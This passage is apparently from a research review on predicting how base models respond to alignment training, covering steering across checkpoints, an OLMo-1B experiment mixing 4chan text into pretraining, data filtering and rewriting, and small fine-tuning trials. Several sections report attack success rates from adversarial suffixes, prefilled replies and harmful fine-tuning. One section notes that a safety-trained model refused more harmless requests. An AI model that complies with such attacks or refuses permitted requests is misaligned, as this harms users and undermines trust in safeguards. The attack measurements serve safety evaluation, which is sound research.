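Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when it rose sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later, and control over them was still weak at the end of training. Before steering could produce anger, the model could already express it when prompted.

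The ID scores rose at around the same time. For anger, they looked like noise until 48% of training, and after 68% they were above 0.8 in the upper layers. However, the score can also rise because activations grow longer, and it does not directly compare the two classes. The discriminability index d′ would measure separation better. The steering coefficient was also fixed, so if activation lengths changed during the run, the relative strength of the steering changed too, which could account for some of the sudden rise at 68%.

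She and colleagues also tried to improve accuracy on four multiple-choice datasets by steering towards the activations for correct answers. This lowered accuracy early in training and raised it later:

| Dataset | Steering starts to help | Largest jump in ID score between layers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 65% of training | 63% |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 90% | 93% |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 98% | 100% |
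| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 99% | 99% |

The match is close, but it covers only four datasets, and two of them changed at the very end. The comparison is also between tasks within one training run, not between differently trained models.

### The fine-tune before each measurement

The base models continued prompts instead of answering them, so the researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on conversations before testing it. These results therefore do not strictly describe base models. Even after fine-tuning, one model responded to "You are stupid, I do not like you anymore!!!!" by thanking the user for the compliment.

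The fine-tuning was light, but the paper is unclear about how much data it used. The paper describes one pass over a tenth of the dialogue data, which would be about 46 million tokens, but the listed training settings imply only about half a million. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose by 0 to 2.7 points, depending on the checkpoint.

This matters because later checkpoints may learn to hold a conversation from fewer examples. If so, anger might have become steerable at 68% because the fine-tune began to work well enough at that point, even if the model's representation of anger had not changed much. Testing each checkpoint after several different amounts of fine-tuning would help separate the two explanations.

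A developer could still use such a test, since a light fine-tune takes far less compute than full post-training. They would need to give every candidate the same fine-tune and count it as part of the measurement.

The study did not vary model size either. Crystal and Amber both have about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers published ID scores but no steering results for Amber's checkpoints. The evidence about when a model becomes steerable therefore comes from one training run. The researchers also did not put the checkpoints through full post-training, so nobody knows whether the more steerable ones would have become better aligned.

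### OLMo-3 before and after post-training

OLMo-3's developers published the base model and the model after each stage of post-training, which lets researchers test a base model without a preliminary fine-tune. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) compared seven of these versions. Its method, also called AntiPaSTO, trains an adapter that rotates and rescales parts of the model's weight matrices instead of adding a steering vector. The adapter learns from 800 pairs of prompts that differ in whether they call the model honest or dishonest. One setting of the adapter should then make the model favour honesty, and the opposite setting dishonesty.

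Clark tested the adapter on 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to tell a white lie to an employer. The model had to answer "My choice: Yes" or "My choice: No". The score, Steering F1, rises when answers flip in the intended direction and falls when they flip in the wrong direction or on unrelated questions, such as a choice between red and blue.

| Stage | Chat branch | Reasoning branch |
|---|---|---|
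| Base model | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| After SFT | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| After DPO | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| After RL | 0.3 | 6.4 |

In both branches, steerability was higher after SFT than in the base model and fell after DPO. RL then lowered it slightly in the chat branch and raised it in the reasoning branch. Clark suggests that the chat branch's safety training installed filters that block attempts to change the model's persona, and that reasoning training kept the reasoning model's internal structure more flexible.

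The scores are too uncertain to establish this. Clark reports that results typically vary by 5 to 7 points between random seeds, and the whole range in the table is 6.4 points. The method also worked poorly on OLMo-3 in general compared with the much smaller Gemma-3-1B, which scored 31.2. The study covered only honesty for OLMo-3, and all seven versions share one base model, so it cannot show whether a base model's steerability predicts how well post-training will work.

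### What a base model's zero means

Steering flipped none of the base model's answers about honesty. The base model may have no usable concept of honesty, or the test may not have suited a base model. Clark considers the second explanation possible, and two details support it. Telling the base model to act honestly or dishonestly did not flip any of these answers either. The base model also appears to have put about 90% of its probability on the two permitted answers, so it could produce the format, but it may have given one answer much more probability than the other whatever the question. In that case, steering could have shifted the probabilities without flipping any answers. Reporting the change in log-odds as well as the flips would show whether it did.

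Moskvoretskii and colleagues got a very different result with OLMo-3's 7-billion-parameter base model by using a format that suits it. They described a character called Alex, gave the model openings such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet", and let it continue the text. They computed a steering vector from continuations in which Alex was evil or kind, then added it while the model continued new openings that didn't describe Alex's character. They did the same for sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

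Steering worked after only 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. In an example from 21 billion tokens, the steered model was given an opening about business competitors and continued it by having a character named Alex kill them. Random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had little effect. Humour was much harder to steer than the other traits, even at the end of pretraining. Apertus-8B could also be steered early in its training, though its first public checkpoint came 1.4% of the way through.

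These results show that a base model can be steerable long before it can follow instructions. They don't directly contradict Clark's, because the traits and steering methods were different, and nobody seems to have steered the base model's honesty with text continuations. But they make it risky to treat 68% as the point at which models generally become steerable. The gap between 0.22% and 68% could come from differences in the model, the concept, how the vector was built, the steering strength or the format.

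The format of the text can change the size of the steering effect, even within one checkpoint. Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the same evil vector to three kinds of text and scored the results from 0 to 100. The score rose by 6.7 points in stories, 11.2 in descriptions of what Alex would do and 21.5 in dialogues. A developer should therefore use the same formats, preferably more than one, for every checkpoint.

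There is a third possible reason for a zero. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found concepts that were present in a model's activations but not aligned with its output, so steering along them had no effect. Combining a probe with two kinds of steering test can help to tell the explanations apart:

| Probe on held-out text | Steering text continuations | Steering forced choices | Likely explanation |
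|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | No effect | No effect | The concept is missing, or the text pairs do not capture it |
| Succeeds | No effect | No effect | The steering direction does not influence the output |
| Succeeds | Works | No effect | The model cannot use the question format |

To confirm the last explanation, the researcher can put a few solved examples before each question, which teaches the format without changing the weights. If that fails, a light fine-tune on unrelated conversations may work. A zero that disappears after either step should not count against a checkpoint.

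## The OLMo-1B experiment with toxic pretraining text

Few experiments have compared probe or steering results on several base models with the outcome of post-training. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* comes closest to a full comparison. Li, Chen and colleagues pretrained a series of small models on different amounts of toxic text, then steered them and post-trained them with SFT and DPO. They also probed the models trained on two of the mixtures. Earlier work had found that alignment training bypasses the mechanism that produces toxic text but leaves it in place. Li, Chen and colleagues reasoned that if post-training can't remove the mechanism, it might help for the model to represent toxicity clearly from the start.

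### Superposition and entanglement

A language model probably represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions cannot all be perpendicular to each other. Some must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Because of this overlap, steering a model away from one concept can also affect others. If the directions for toxicity and slang had a cosine similarity of 0.8, pushing an activation 10 units away from toxicity would also move it 8 units away from slang.

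Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. They take the absolute value because two opposite directions are as entangled as two identical ones.

Suppose that three concepts share a plane. If their directions are spread as evenly as possible, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them move to within 20 degrees of each other and the third sits 80 degrees from both, the third's entanglement falls to 0.17 but the other two rise to 0.94. One concept can therefore get a cleaner direction at the expense of others. For *N* directions in *M* dimensions, the largest entanglement can never be lower than

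√[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)].

### Twelve features in four dimensions

To see how the amount of data affects entanglement, the researchers trained tiny transformers on sequences generated by three cyclic Markov chains, which are rules for stepping from one symbol to the next. All three chains used the same four symbols, but in different orders. Each chain could produce four distinct sequences, which makes 12 features in total. The transformers had only four dimensions for representing these features, so the bound above is 0.43.

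The researchers then made one chain rarer than the others and trained ten models at each level of rarity. The rare chain's features were more entangled than the other features. As the chain became more common, this entanglement dropped sharply and approached the other features' average of about 0.8.

A filtered web corpus contains little toxic text, so by analogy, a model trained on it may represent toxicity along directions that it also uses for more common concepts. Strong steering would then damage those concepts too. The toy experiment supports adding some toxic text, but it doesn't explain why steering became less effective again in the larger models when too much was added.

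### Six mixtures of C4 and 4chan

The main experiment used the architecture of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The clean text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. Every model was trained on the same amount of C4, so raising the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25%, in steps of five percentage points, increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. The team trained two models per mixture, with different random seeds. Each run took under 200 GPU-hours, about a hundredth of what Tice and colleagues used for each of their models.

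Keeping the clean text constant ensures that no model does worse because it missed useful web pages, but it also means the model with the most 4chan text trained on 28% more tokens than the clean one. The researchers checked whether the extra training affected general knowledge by comparing checkpoints after equal numbers of tokens. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, rose from 31.2% with no toxic text to 32.8% at a 20% share, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. They did not publish the same check for steering, SFT or DPO, so extra training could account for some of those results.

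Before any intervention, models pretrained on a larger share of 4chan text wrote more toxic text, at least up to a share of 20%. They were also more accurate on yes-or-no questions about whether a statement was toxic, and this improvement continued up to 25%.

### The probe result

The researchers fitted a separate linear probe to each of the model's 384 attention heads, the units within each layer that move information between tokens. They took texts from ToxiGen, a dataset of benign and hateful statements about 13 demographic groups, and used about 7,200 to fit each probe and about 1,800 to test it.

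Average accuracy was about 0.9 points higher in the model with 25% toxic text than in the clean model (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The difference is small, but the toxic-trained model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which could matter more than the average because the steering method uses only the best heads. The interval appears to come from variation between heads, so it does not measure how much the result would change if both models were retrained.

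Li and colleagues describe toxicity as less entangled in the models trained on more 4chan text, but they did not measure entanglement in these models. That would require measuring how much toxicity's direction overlaps with the directions of other concepts. Higher probe accuracy shows that toxicity is easier to read from the activations, which can happen without any change in this overlap.

They also listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about six toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the model trained with toxic text. Most tokens on both lists have no obvious connection to toxicity, so the comparison adds little evidence.

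### Steering the clean and toxic models

The steering method, inference-time intervention, works during text generation by shifting the activations of the 30 attention heads with the most accurate probes. The researchers used three steering strengths and had the models continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished sentences chosen to draw out toxic continuations. Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, scored the continuations from 0 to 100. The researchers used loss on ordinary web text to measure the damage to general ability.

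The table compares the clean model with the one whose pretraining text was 10% toxic. RTP stands for RealToxicityPrompts, and lower numbers are better in every column.

| Intervention | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RTP | Clean: loss | 10% toxic: ToxiGen | 10% toxic: RTP | 10% toxic: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
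| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Weak steering lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 36.3 and the 10% model's from 49.5 to 16.3. The 10% model's reduction was more than six times as large, although the loss rose by 0.03 in both cases. The 10% model finished 20 points less toxic than the clean model, despite starting 8 points more toxic.

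Strong steering raised the 10% model's loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose by 84% for the 10% model and 32% for the clean model. One possible reason for the difference is that the same nominal strength pushed the 10% model's activations further.

Comparing the two models at similar losses avoids this problem. The 10% model with medium steering had a loss of 2.85, and the clean model with strong steering had a loss of 2.88. The 10% model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 compared with 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 compared with 13.3). So the 10% model has a clear advantage under light steering, but under heavy steering it keeps that advantage on only one of the two tests. ToxiGen may favour the method, because the researchers also used ToxiGen texts to find the most accurate heads.

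The prompt had the smallest side effect of all. It barely lowered the clean model's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts but lowered the 10% model's by 21 points, with no measurable rise in loss. This suggests that the benefit of pretraining on toxic text isn't specific to steering.

A further test with adversarial suffixes is less convincing. Without steering, attacks succeeded on 80% of harmful requests for the clean model and 82% for the 10% model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%, but with 200 requests per model, that 7.5-point gap is only about 1.5 standard errors. Strong steering had also damaged the 10% model more, which may have made it less able to give a harmful answer.

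### SFT and DPO on the same mixtures

Li and colleagues also applied SFT with general instruction data and DPO with UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. Neither dataset was designed to reduce toxicity.

| Share of 4chan text | SFT: ToxiGen | SFT: RTP | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
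| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

After DPO, the 10% model scored 27.5 on ToxiGen, compared with 38.9 for the clean model. After SFT, the difference was only 1.7 points. If toxicity were the only concern, a developer planning to use DPO would therefore have a strong reason to add toxic text, but one planning to use SFT alone would have little reason to do so.

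The results differ when measured by improvement instead of final score. SFT lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score by 2 points and the 10% model's by 12, while DPO lowered them by 2.5 and 22 points. By this measure, the 10% model was much easier to detoxify with SFT, but most of that improvement only removed the toxicity that the 4chan text had added.

The paper doesn't explain why DPO benefits so much more than SFT. One possibility is that DPO, unlike SFT, lets a model that represents toxicity clearly learn from the contrast within each preference pair, even when the pairs are mostly about helpfulness.

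### Which mixture each signal would have chosen

The experiment has both signals and outcomes, so it can serve as a small test of forecasting. Suppose a developer had these base models and wanted the one that would be least toxic after post-training.

Someone choosing the base model that wrote the least toxic text would have picked the clean one, which was the worst choice for SFT, DPO and steering.

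The model with the most toxic pretraining text, 25%, was the best at recognising toxicity, but it was not the best choice for steering or DPO. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% and rose at higher shares, though it stayed below the clean model's level. DPO worked best at 10% or 15%, depending on the test, and was less effective at 20%.

The probe result is harder to judge because the researchers published it only for the 0% and 25% mixtures, which it ranked correctly for steering. If probe accuracy kept rising with the share of toxic text, as recognition did, a developer relying on probes would also have picked 25% and missed the best mixture. If accuracy peaked near 10%, probes would have worked well. Probing the four mixtures in between would show which happened and would take very little compute.

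The steering test would have been the best predictor. Its top-ranked mixture, with 10% toxic text, was also the best for DPO on RealToxicityPrompts and within a point of the best on ToxiGen. This is some of the most direct evidence that steering efficiency can predict how well a base model responds to post-training. But the experiment covered only one concept and a handful of mixtures, and it used the same prompts to measure both steering efficiency and the outcome of post-training.

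### How far the result might extend

The experiment covers one model size, one concept and two training runs per mixture. This evidence is too narrow to support Li and colleagues' claim that their finding definitively answers whether developers should filter toxic text.

Adding 4chan data also changes the style of the pretraining text, not just its toxicity. Forum posts are informal, argumentative and conversational, while C4 consists mostly of ordinary web pages. Some of the improvement under prompting and DPO could come from training on more dialogue. Training another model with the same amount of polite forum text in place of the 4chan data would test this.

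It is also unclear how the best share of toxic data would change with more training. OLMo-2-1B, a later model of about the same size, was trained on roughly 4 trillion tokens, more than 150 times as many as any model here. If a concept needs a certain number of examples, as Merullo and colleagues found for facts, a large filtered corpus may already contain enough examples. If 0.1% of 4 trillion tokens were toxic, that would be 4 billion tokens, nearly twice the amount in the 10% mixture, and adding more might do little. If the concept's share of the data matters instead, as in the toy experiment, filtering would remain a problem at any scale.

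### A related experiment with the last data before post-training

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication or a larger version of the 4chan experiment. The closest work is *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026). They took an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint that had trained on 49 billion tokens, and trained copies of it on another 500 million tokens from different sources. One copy trained on ordinary web text, and another on safety text that included harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. All the copies then went through identical SFT and DPO.

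After SFT, these two copies scored within about a point of each other on refusal, capability and instruction following. DPO then made both refuse fewer harmful requests, because its preference pairs rewarded helpfulness. Refusal fell 32 points in the copy with web text and 24 points in the copy with safety text. RL on an arithmetic task produced a similar gap, lowering refusal by 17 points in the web-text copy and 6 points in the safety-text copy.

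As in the 4chan experiment, the effect of different pretraining data was almost invisible after SFT but large after DPO. The content also mattered, since prose about values and AI governance gave no consistent protection even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text. The safety text combined bad examples with corrections, so the experiment cannot show whether the bad examples helped.

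When Lu and colleagues trained models on both safety text and web text, the protection mostly disappeared if the web text came last. The protection also shrank as the amount of earlier training grew. The same 500 million tokens of safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal after 49 billion earlier tokens, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The 3.0 figure varied so much between seeds that the effect could easily be zero.

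These results suggest that share matters more than absolute amount, at least for text a model is trained on last. The model trained with safety text was better protected, but it also refused more harmless requests.

### Filtering and rewriting

Before the 4chan experiment, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made models less likely to produce toxicity but worse at identifying it. It also found that fine-tuning reduced the effects of data choices without eliminating them.

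Maini and colleagues also found that pretraining only on the safest text did not lower the attack success rate. After safety tuning and mathematics fine-tuning, the rate was 43.8%, compared with 38.8% for a model pretrained on unfiltered text. Rewriting unsafe passages to explain the harm lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals brought it to 25.1%, and adding educational text about ethics brought it to 20.0%. A model may therefore need to learn about harmful material, but not from the original text. The 4chan experiment did not include rewritten text, so it did not test whether raw toxic text has any advantage over it.

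Rewriting did worse than filtering in an artificial setting. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an imaginary medical world in which compounds cause good or bad outcomes. Saying what a given compound does counts as safe, but naming a compound that causes a particular harm counts as unsafe. The researchers trained small models on different versions of the data, then tried to get harmful answers from them.

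Removing the harmful statements left an attack success rate of 31% when the attacker supplied the first words of the reply, and 43% after harmless fine-tuning. Rewriting the statements as warnings gave rates of 43% and 62%, respectively. The models could infer the harmful answers from safe statements about side effects. Removing every mention of a bad outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%.

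Li, Tang and colleagues also retested the public model that Maini and colleagues had built with filtered and rewritten text. It refused nearly all direct requests. But after fine-tuning on harmful examples, it complied more than 75% of the time, and more than 60% of the time even with SafeBeam, so the benefit of rewritten data may depend on the attack.

Other researchers have reduced toxicity by cleaning the data or limiting what a model learns from it. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting a corpus to remove toxicity made models much less toxic with almost no effect on downstream tasks. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) identifies the training tokens that contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. This reduced toxicity up to tenfold compared with ordinary training and up to threefold compared with methods such as DPO.

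These results show that developers can get low toxicity without adding toxic text, but they don't directly contradict the 4chan experiment, where DPO also did little for the model trained on clean data. A more informative test would compare one of these methods with DPO on a model with added toxic text.

The clearest contrary result comes from filtering a topic rather than a tone. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from pretraining as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, then trained 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer others. A model pretrained with a placeholder in place of each medical token refused new medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, and refused other questions no more often. Removing whole medical documents instead produced a model that refused ordinary questions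 almost as often as medical ones.

Linear probes were poor predictors of these differences. The filtered models were only slightly worse than the unfiltered one at separating medical from non-medical text, and the gap was smaller in larger models. A developer choosing by probe accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the model that learned refusal best.

Rathi and Radford suggest that refusing a topic filtered from the pretraining data is easy because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic statements often use common words in hostile ways, so a model that has seen few of them can't rely on unfamiliar words to recognize them. If this is right, filtering out a topic could make a base model easier to align on that topic, while filtering out toxic text could make it harder to detoxify.

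## Running small fine-tuning trials

Another way to forecast the result of post-training is to fine-tune every candidate checkpoint on a small amount of alignment data and extrapolate. This is more direct than probing or steering because it changes the weights, as post-training does. It takes more compute than either, but much less than full post-training. RuDE also included small trials, 200-step RL runs on three base models, but used them to check its method, not to choose a model. The main risk is that the checkpoint with the lowest misbehaviour rate after a few hundred examples may not have the lowest rate after a hundred thousand.

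### How to run a trial

The researcher shuffles a set of alignment examples and takes nested subsets, such as the first 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000. Every checkpoint trains on the same subsets. Because each subset contains all the smaller ones, a change in results from one size to the next is less likely to come from a lucky draw of examples. Each size needs its own complete run because most recipes lower the learning rate towards the end, so stopping a long run early gives a different result from finishing a short one.

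Using one learning rate for every checkpoint would make the comparison unfair, as using one steering strength would, because the best rate can depend on how long the model has trained. The researcher should try the same list of rates on each checkpoint and choose the best rate for each checkpoint using prompts that are not in the final test.

Each run also needs repeating with several random seeds. Results can vary even within a run. Across 75 runs in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the best and worst checkpoints of the same run differed in accuracy by a median of 3.5 percentage points. With limited validation data, the checkpoint that scores best may do so partly by luck, so it is safer to test the last checkpoint of every run than to pick the best-scoring one.

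A base model fine-tuned on only 100 examples may still continue the prompt instead of answering it, and a grader could count that continuation as harmless. To address this, evaluators can first give all the candidates the same short fine-tune on ordinary instruction data, then report how many replies answer the request at all.

The last step is to fit a learning curve to the results, such as

M(n) = M∞ + a·n^(−β),

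where M(n) is the misbehaviour rate after *n* examples, M∞ is the rate at which the curve levels off, and β sets how quickly it falls. The number of examples needed to reach a threshold τ above M∞ is then

n_τ = [a / (τ − M∞)]^(1/β).

The curve has three unknowns, so it can pass through almost any three points. With a fourth size, researchers can fit the curve to the three smaller sizes and check whether it predicts the result at the largest.

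The four sizes above add up to 4,400 examples. Repeating them with five learning rates and three seeds brings the total to 66,000 examples per checkpoint, about 3% of the number in Tice and colleagues' SFT set.

### A trial that picks the wrong checkpoint

Suppose that checkpoint A misbehaves on 40% of test prompts after 100 examples, and that its rate halves with every tenfold increase in data. Checkpoint B starts at 30%, but its rate falls by only a quarter each time. (These numbers are invented, and neither curve levels off.)

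| Alignment examples | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 30% | B |
| 1,000 | 20% | 22.5% | A |
| 10,000 | 10% | 16.9% | A |
| 100,000 | 5% | 12.7% | A |

The curves cross at about 510 examples. A developer who stopped at 100 would choose B, which misbehaves more than twice as often as A after 100,000. The ranking also depends on the threshold. B needs slightly fewer examples than A to reach 25% (about 430 compared with 480), but far more to reach 10% (about 660,000 compared with 10,000).

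Running the trial at 1,000 examples would not be enough by itself. With 200 test prompts, B's early lead of ten points is about two standard errors, so it looks real. A's lead of 2.5 points at 1,000 examples is only 0.6 standard errors, so the developer would see a tie.

The slopes are the useful result, but extrapolating them magnifies the noise. From the results at 100 and 1,000 examples, the developer would forecast a rate of 5% for A after 100,000 examples. Sampling error in the test alone gives that forecast a 95% range of about 2% to 12%. The range for B is about 5% to 30%, so the two overlap. With 2,000 test prompts, the ranges shrink to about 4% to 7% for A and 10% to 17% for B. Extra test prompts are therefore a good use of compute in a small trial, since generating a few thousand short answers usually takes much less compute than another round of training runs.

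More prompts do not help if the learning curve changes shape. A checkpoint can improve steadily up to 3,000 examples and then level off, and this may not be predictable from the early points.

### Forecasting fine-tuned performance without a trial

A trial is worth running only if it gives a better forecast than measurements that need no training. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested several such measurements on models of the same size. They continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in 50 ways, varying the training objective, the mixture of domains, and how they filtered and labelled the data. They then fine-tuned every variant on commonsense reasoning, answering questions using retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory. For each of the 1,225 pairs of variants, they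 tested whether the measurements predicted which model would score higher after fine-tuning.

Choosing the model with the lower perplexity was wrong more than 60% of the time on all three tasks, which is worse than guessing. On commonsense reasoning, the error rate was 69.4%. The best single alternative was the base model's score on the retrieved-document questions with five solved examples in the prompt, which cut the error rate on that task to 31.3%. A classifier that combined five measurements cut it to about 25%.

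Perplexity was still informative despite its 69.4% error rate, because choosing the model with the higher perplexity would have been wrong only 30.6% of the time, about as good as the best alternative. The reversal may have come from the choice of variants. Some of the 50 learned to fill in missing passages as well as, or instead of, predicting the next token, which can make a model worse at next-token prediction but easier to fine-tune. A developer whose candidates all trained only on next-token prediction should not expect perplexity to fail in the same way, or expect higher perplexity to identify the better model.

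The forecasts were also least accurate for the pairs that developers would find hardest to tell apart. Accuracy was close to 50%, even for the classifier, among the fifth of pairs with the most similar results after fine-tuning, and about 90% among the fifth with the largest differences. A developer could use such a forecast to make a shortlist, but it would have to be fairly long. Zeng and colleagues had to keep the top seven or eight models to be sure of including the best one.

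In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) studied which benchmark rankings from pretraining persist after SFT and found that the reliability of this transfer varies widely. They studied task performance, so their results do not show whether the same measurements would predict misbehaviour better or worse.

### When a short trial adds information

Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, ask how long a trial should be. The final score of a fine-tuning run varies with the random seed, so even a perfect forecaster makes some error. They divide the expected squared error after a trial of *c* steps into two parts:

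L(c) = L_int + V_opt(c).

L_int is the error that would remain after watching the whole run. V_opt is the extra error from seeing only the first *c* steps, and it shrinks as the trial gets longer. A trial can help only if the early steps give the forecaster information about the final score that the model and the data did not already provide.

Tasks therefore fall into three kinds. In the first, such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews, uncertainty disappears almost immediately, and measurements without training are nearly as good as a trial. In the second, such as solving GSM8K's grade-school math problems, the model can plateau before it improves, so a short trial is misleading and a longer one is valuable. In the third, the labels are very noisy or the test is unreliable, so L_int dominates and no trial helps much.

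To choose a length, Luo and colleagues assume that V_opt(c) is about K·c^(−α). If each step costs λ and γ converts cost into forecasting error, the best length is

c* = [αK / (γλ)]^(1/(α+1)).

For example, let *K* be 100 and γλ be 0.01. The best trial is then 27 steps long when α is 2, 100 steps when α is 1, and 292 steps when α is 0.5. Although the trial is longest when α is 0.5, it still leaves about 40 times as much reducible error as when α is 2. The theory shows only that uncertainty cannot shrink faster than some power of *c*, under assumptions about how training behaves near its end point, so whether the exact formula holds depends on how well the curve fits.

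To estimate how forecasting error changes with trial length, Luo and colleagues did 1,500 fine-tuning runs with different seeds at each length and used the spread between runs as a stand-in for the error. They intend this calibration to be done in advance, since repeating it for each new checkpoint would take far more compute than the trial saves. They studied how predictable a given combination of model, data and optimiser is, not whether a trial ranks several base models correctly.

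The work measured task performance, so it is unclear which kind of task safety training resembles. A model might learn to refuse obviously harmful requests from a few hundred examples, as it can with sentiment classification. Learning to avoid shortcuts in long agentic tasks could easily be slower, and a trial long enough for refusals might then be much too short.

### More pretraining can make a checkpoint harder to fine-tune

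Later checkpoints from a training run are not always better starting points, so a developer comparing them may need a trial. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found an example in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* when they fine-tuned a series of OLMo-1B checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint and averaged the results of three runs.

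Springer and colleagues found that more pretraining kept improving the base model but eventually made its fine-tuned versions worse, which they call catastrophic overtraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the one with 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2% lower on several reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, level with a checkpoint trained on only 1.5 trillion.

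Developers lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on, so public checkpoints from one run differ in learning rate as well as in amount of training. To remove this confound, Springer and colleagues trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights of each model, perplexity rose more in models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

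They explain this with a simplified network that learns one feature at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But noise of size γ then does extra damage of about 2dγ²σ, where *d* is the width of the network. The change in the loss after adding noise is therefore at least

(2dγ² − σ)σ.

Once the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ², each new one adds more fragility than performance. This point comes later when there is less noise.

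A smaller learning rate can reduce the damage in the same way, but it may also stop the model from learning the new task well. Tuning the rate did not always solve the problem in the small models. For four of the six fine-tuning tasks, general-text perplexity still eventually got worse with more pretraining, and for two, perplexity on the task itself got worse. A trial with one fixed rate would probably exaggerate the weakness of later checkpoints, which is another reason to tune the rate for each one.

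The effect resembles loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn new tasks as training continues, which researchers had studied mainly in small networks and reinforcement learning. Springer and colleagues stress that the overtrained model also loses more of what it had already learned.

The decline may depend on model size, because OLMo models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. A larger model might begin to decline later, or the effect might not be important at that scale.

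*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) gives partial support. After SFT on Anthropic-HH, loss on new conversations from the same dataset fell steadily with more pretraining, but loss on a different chat dataset levelled off or rose slightly. Yet chat models built from later checkpoints won nearly half of their comparisons with the one built from the final checkpoint, so the extra pretraining had little effect on chat quality.

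Although Anthropic-HH includes conversations about harmlessness, Springer and colleagues measured instruction following and capability, not safety. The closest evidence on safety is the TinyLlama experiment in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, where later checkpoints lost their safe behaviour faster when researchers trained them on unsafe examples. Neither result shows that later checkpoints need more safety data to become safe initially.

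### Perturbing the weights instead of training them

If fragile weights make fine-tuning harder, a developer might be able to skip the trial and measure fragility directly, by adding random noise to the weights and recording how much the loss rises. This takes little compute. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) tested 72 checkpoints with 30 to 600 million parameters. The ratio of margin to spread, computed on tokens the model already predicts correctly, had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the amount of noise a checkpoint could tolerate. Among models trained with the same optimiser, the correlation was 0.87 to 0.93. But the ratio predicts noise tolerance, which is only a possible signal of how fine-tuning will go.

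Noise can also test for something more hopeful than damage. *Neural Thickets* (2026) defines solution density as the probability that a random change to the weights improves a model's score on a task by at least a margin *m*:

δ(m) = P[score(θ + ε) ≥ score(θ) + m],

where ε is the random change. A high density suggests that good solutions are close by and that training should find one easily. It is not the same as robustness, which means that performance stays about the same after a change. A model could have a high density and still be fragile, if many changes helped it and many others did serious harm.

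*Neural Thickets* found that solution density rose steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 models it tested, which were instruction-tuned. This trend creates the same difficulty as RuDE's correlation with size. Before preferring density to standard metrics, a developer would need to know whether it predicts fine-tuned results among base models of the same size, which a comparison across sizes cannot show. For alignment, the score would also have to be a safety score.

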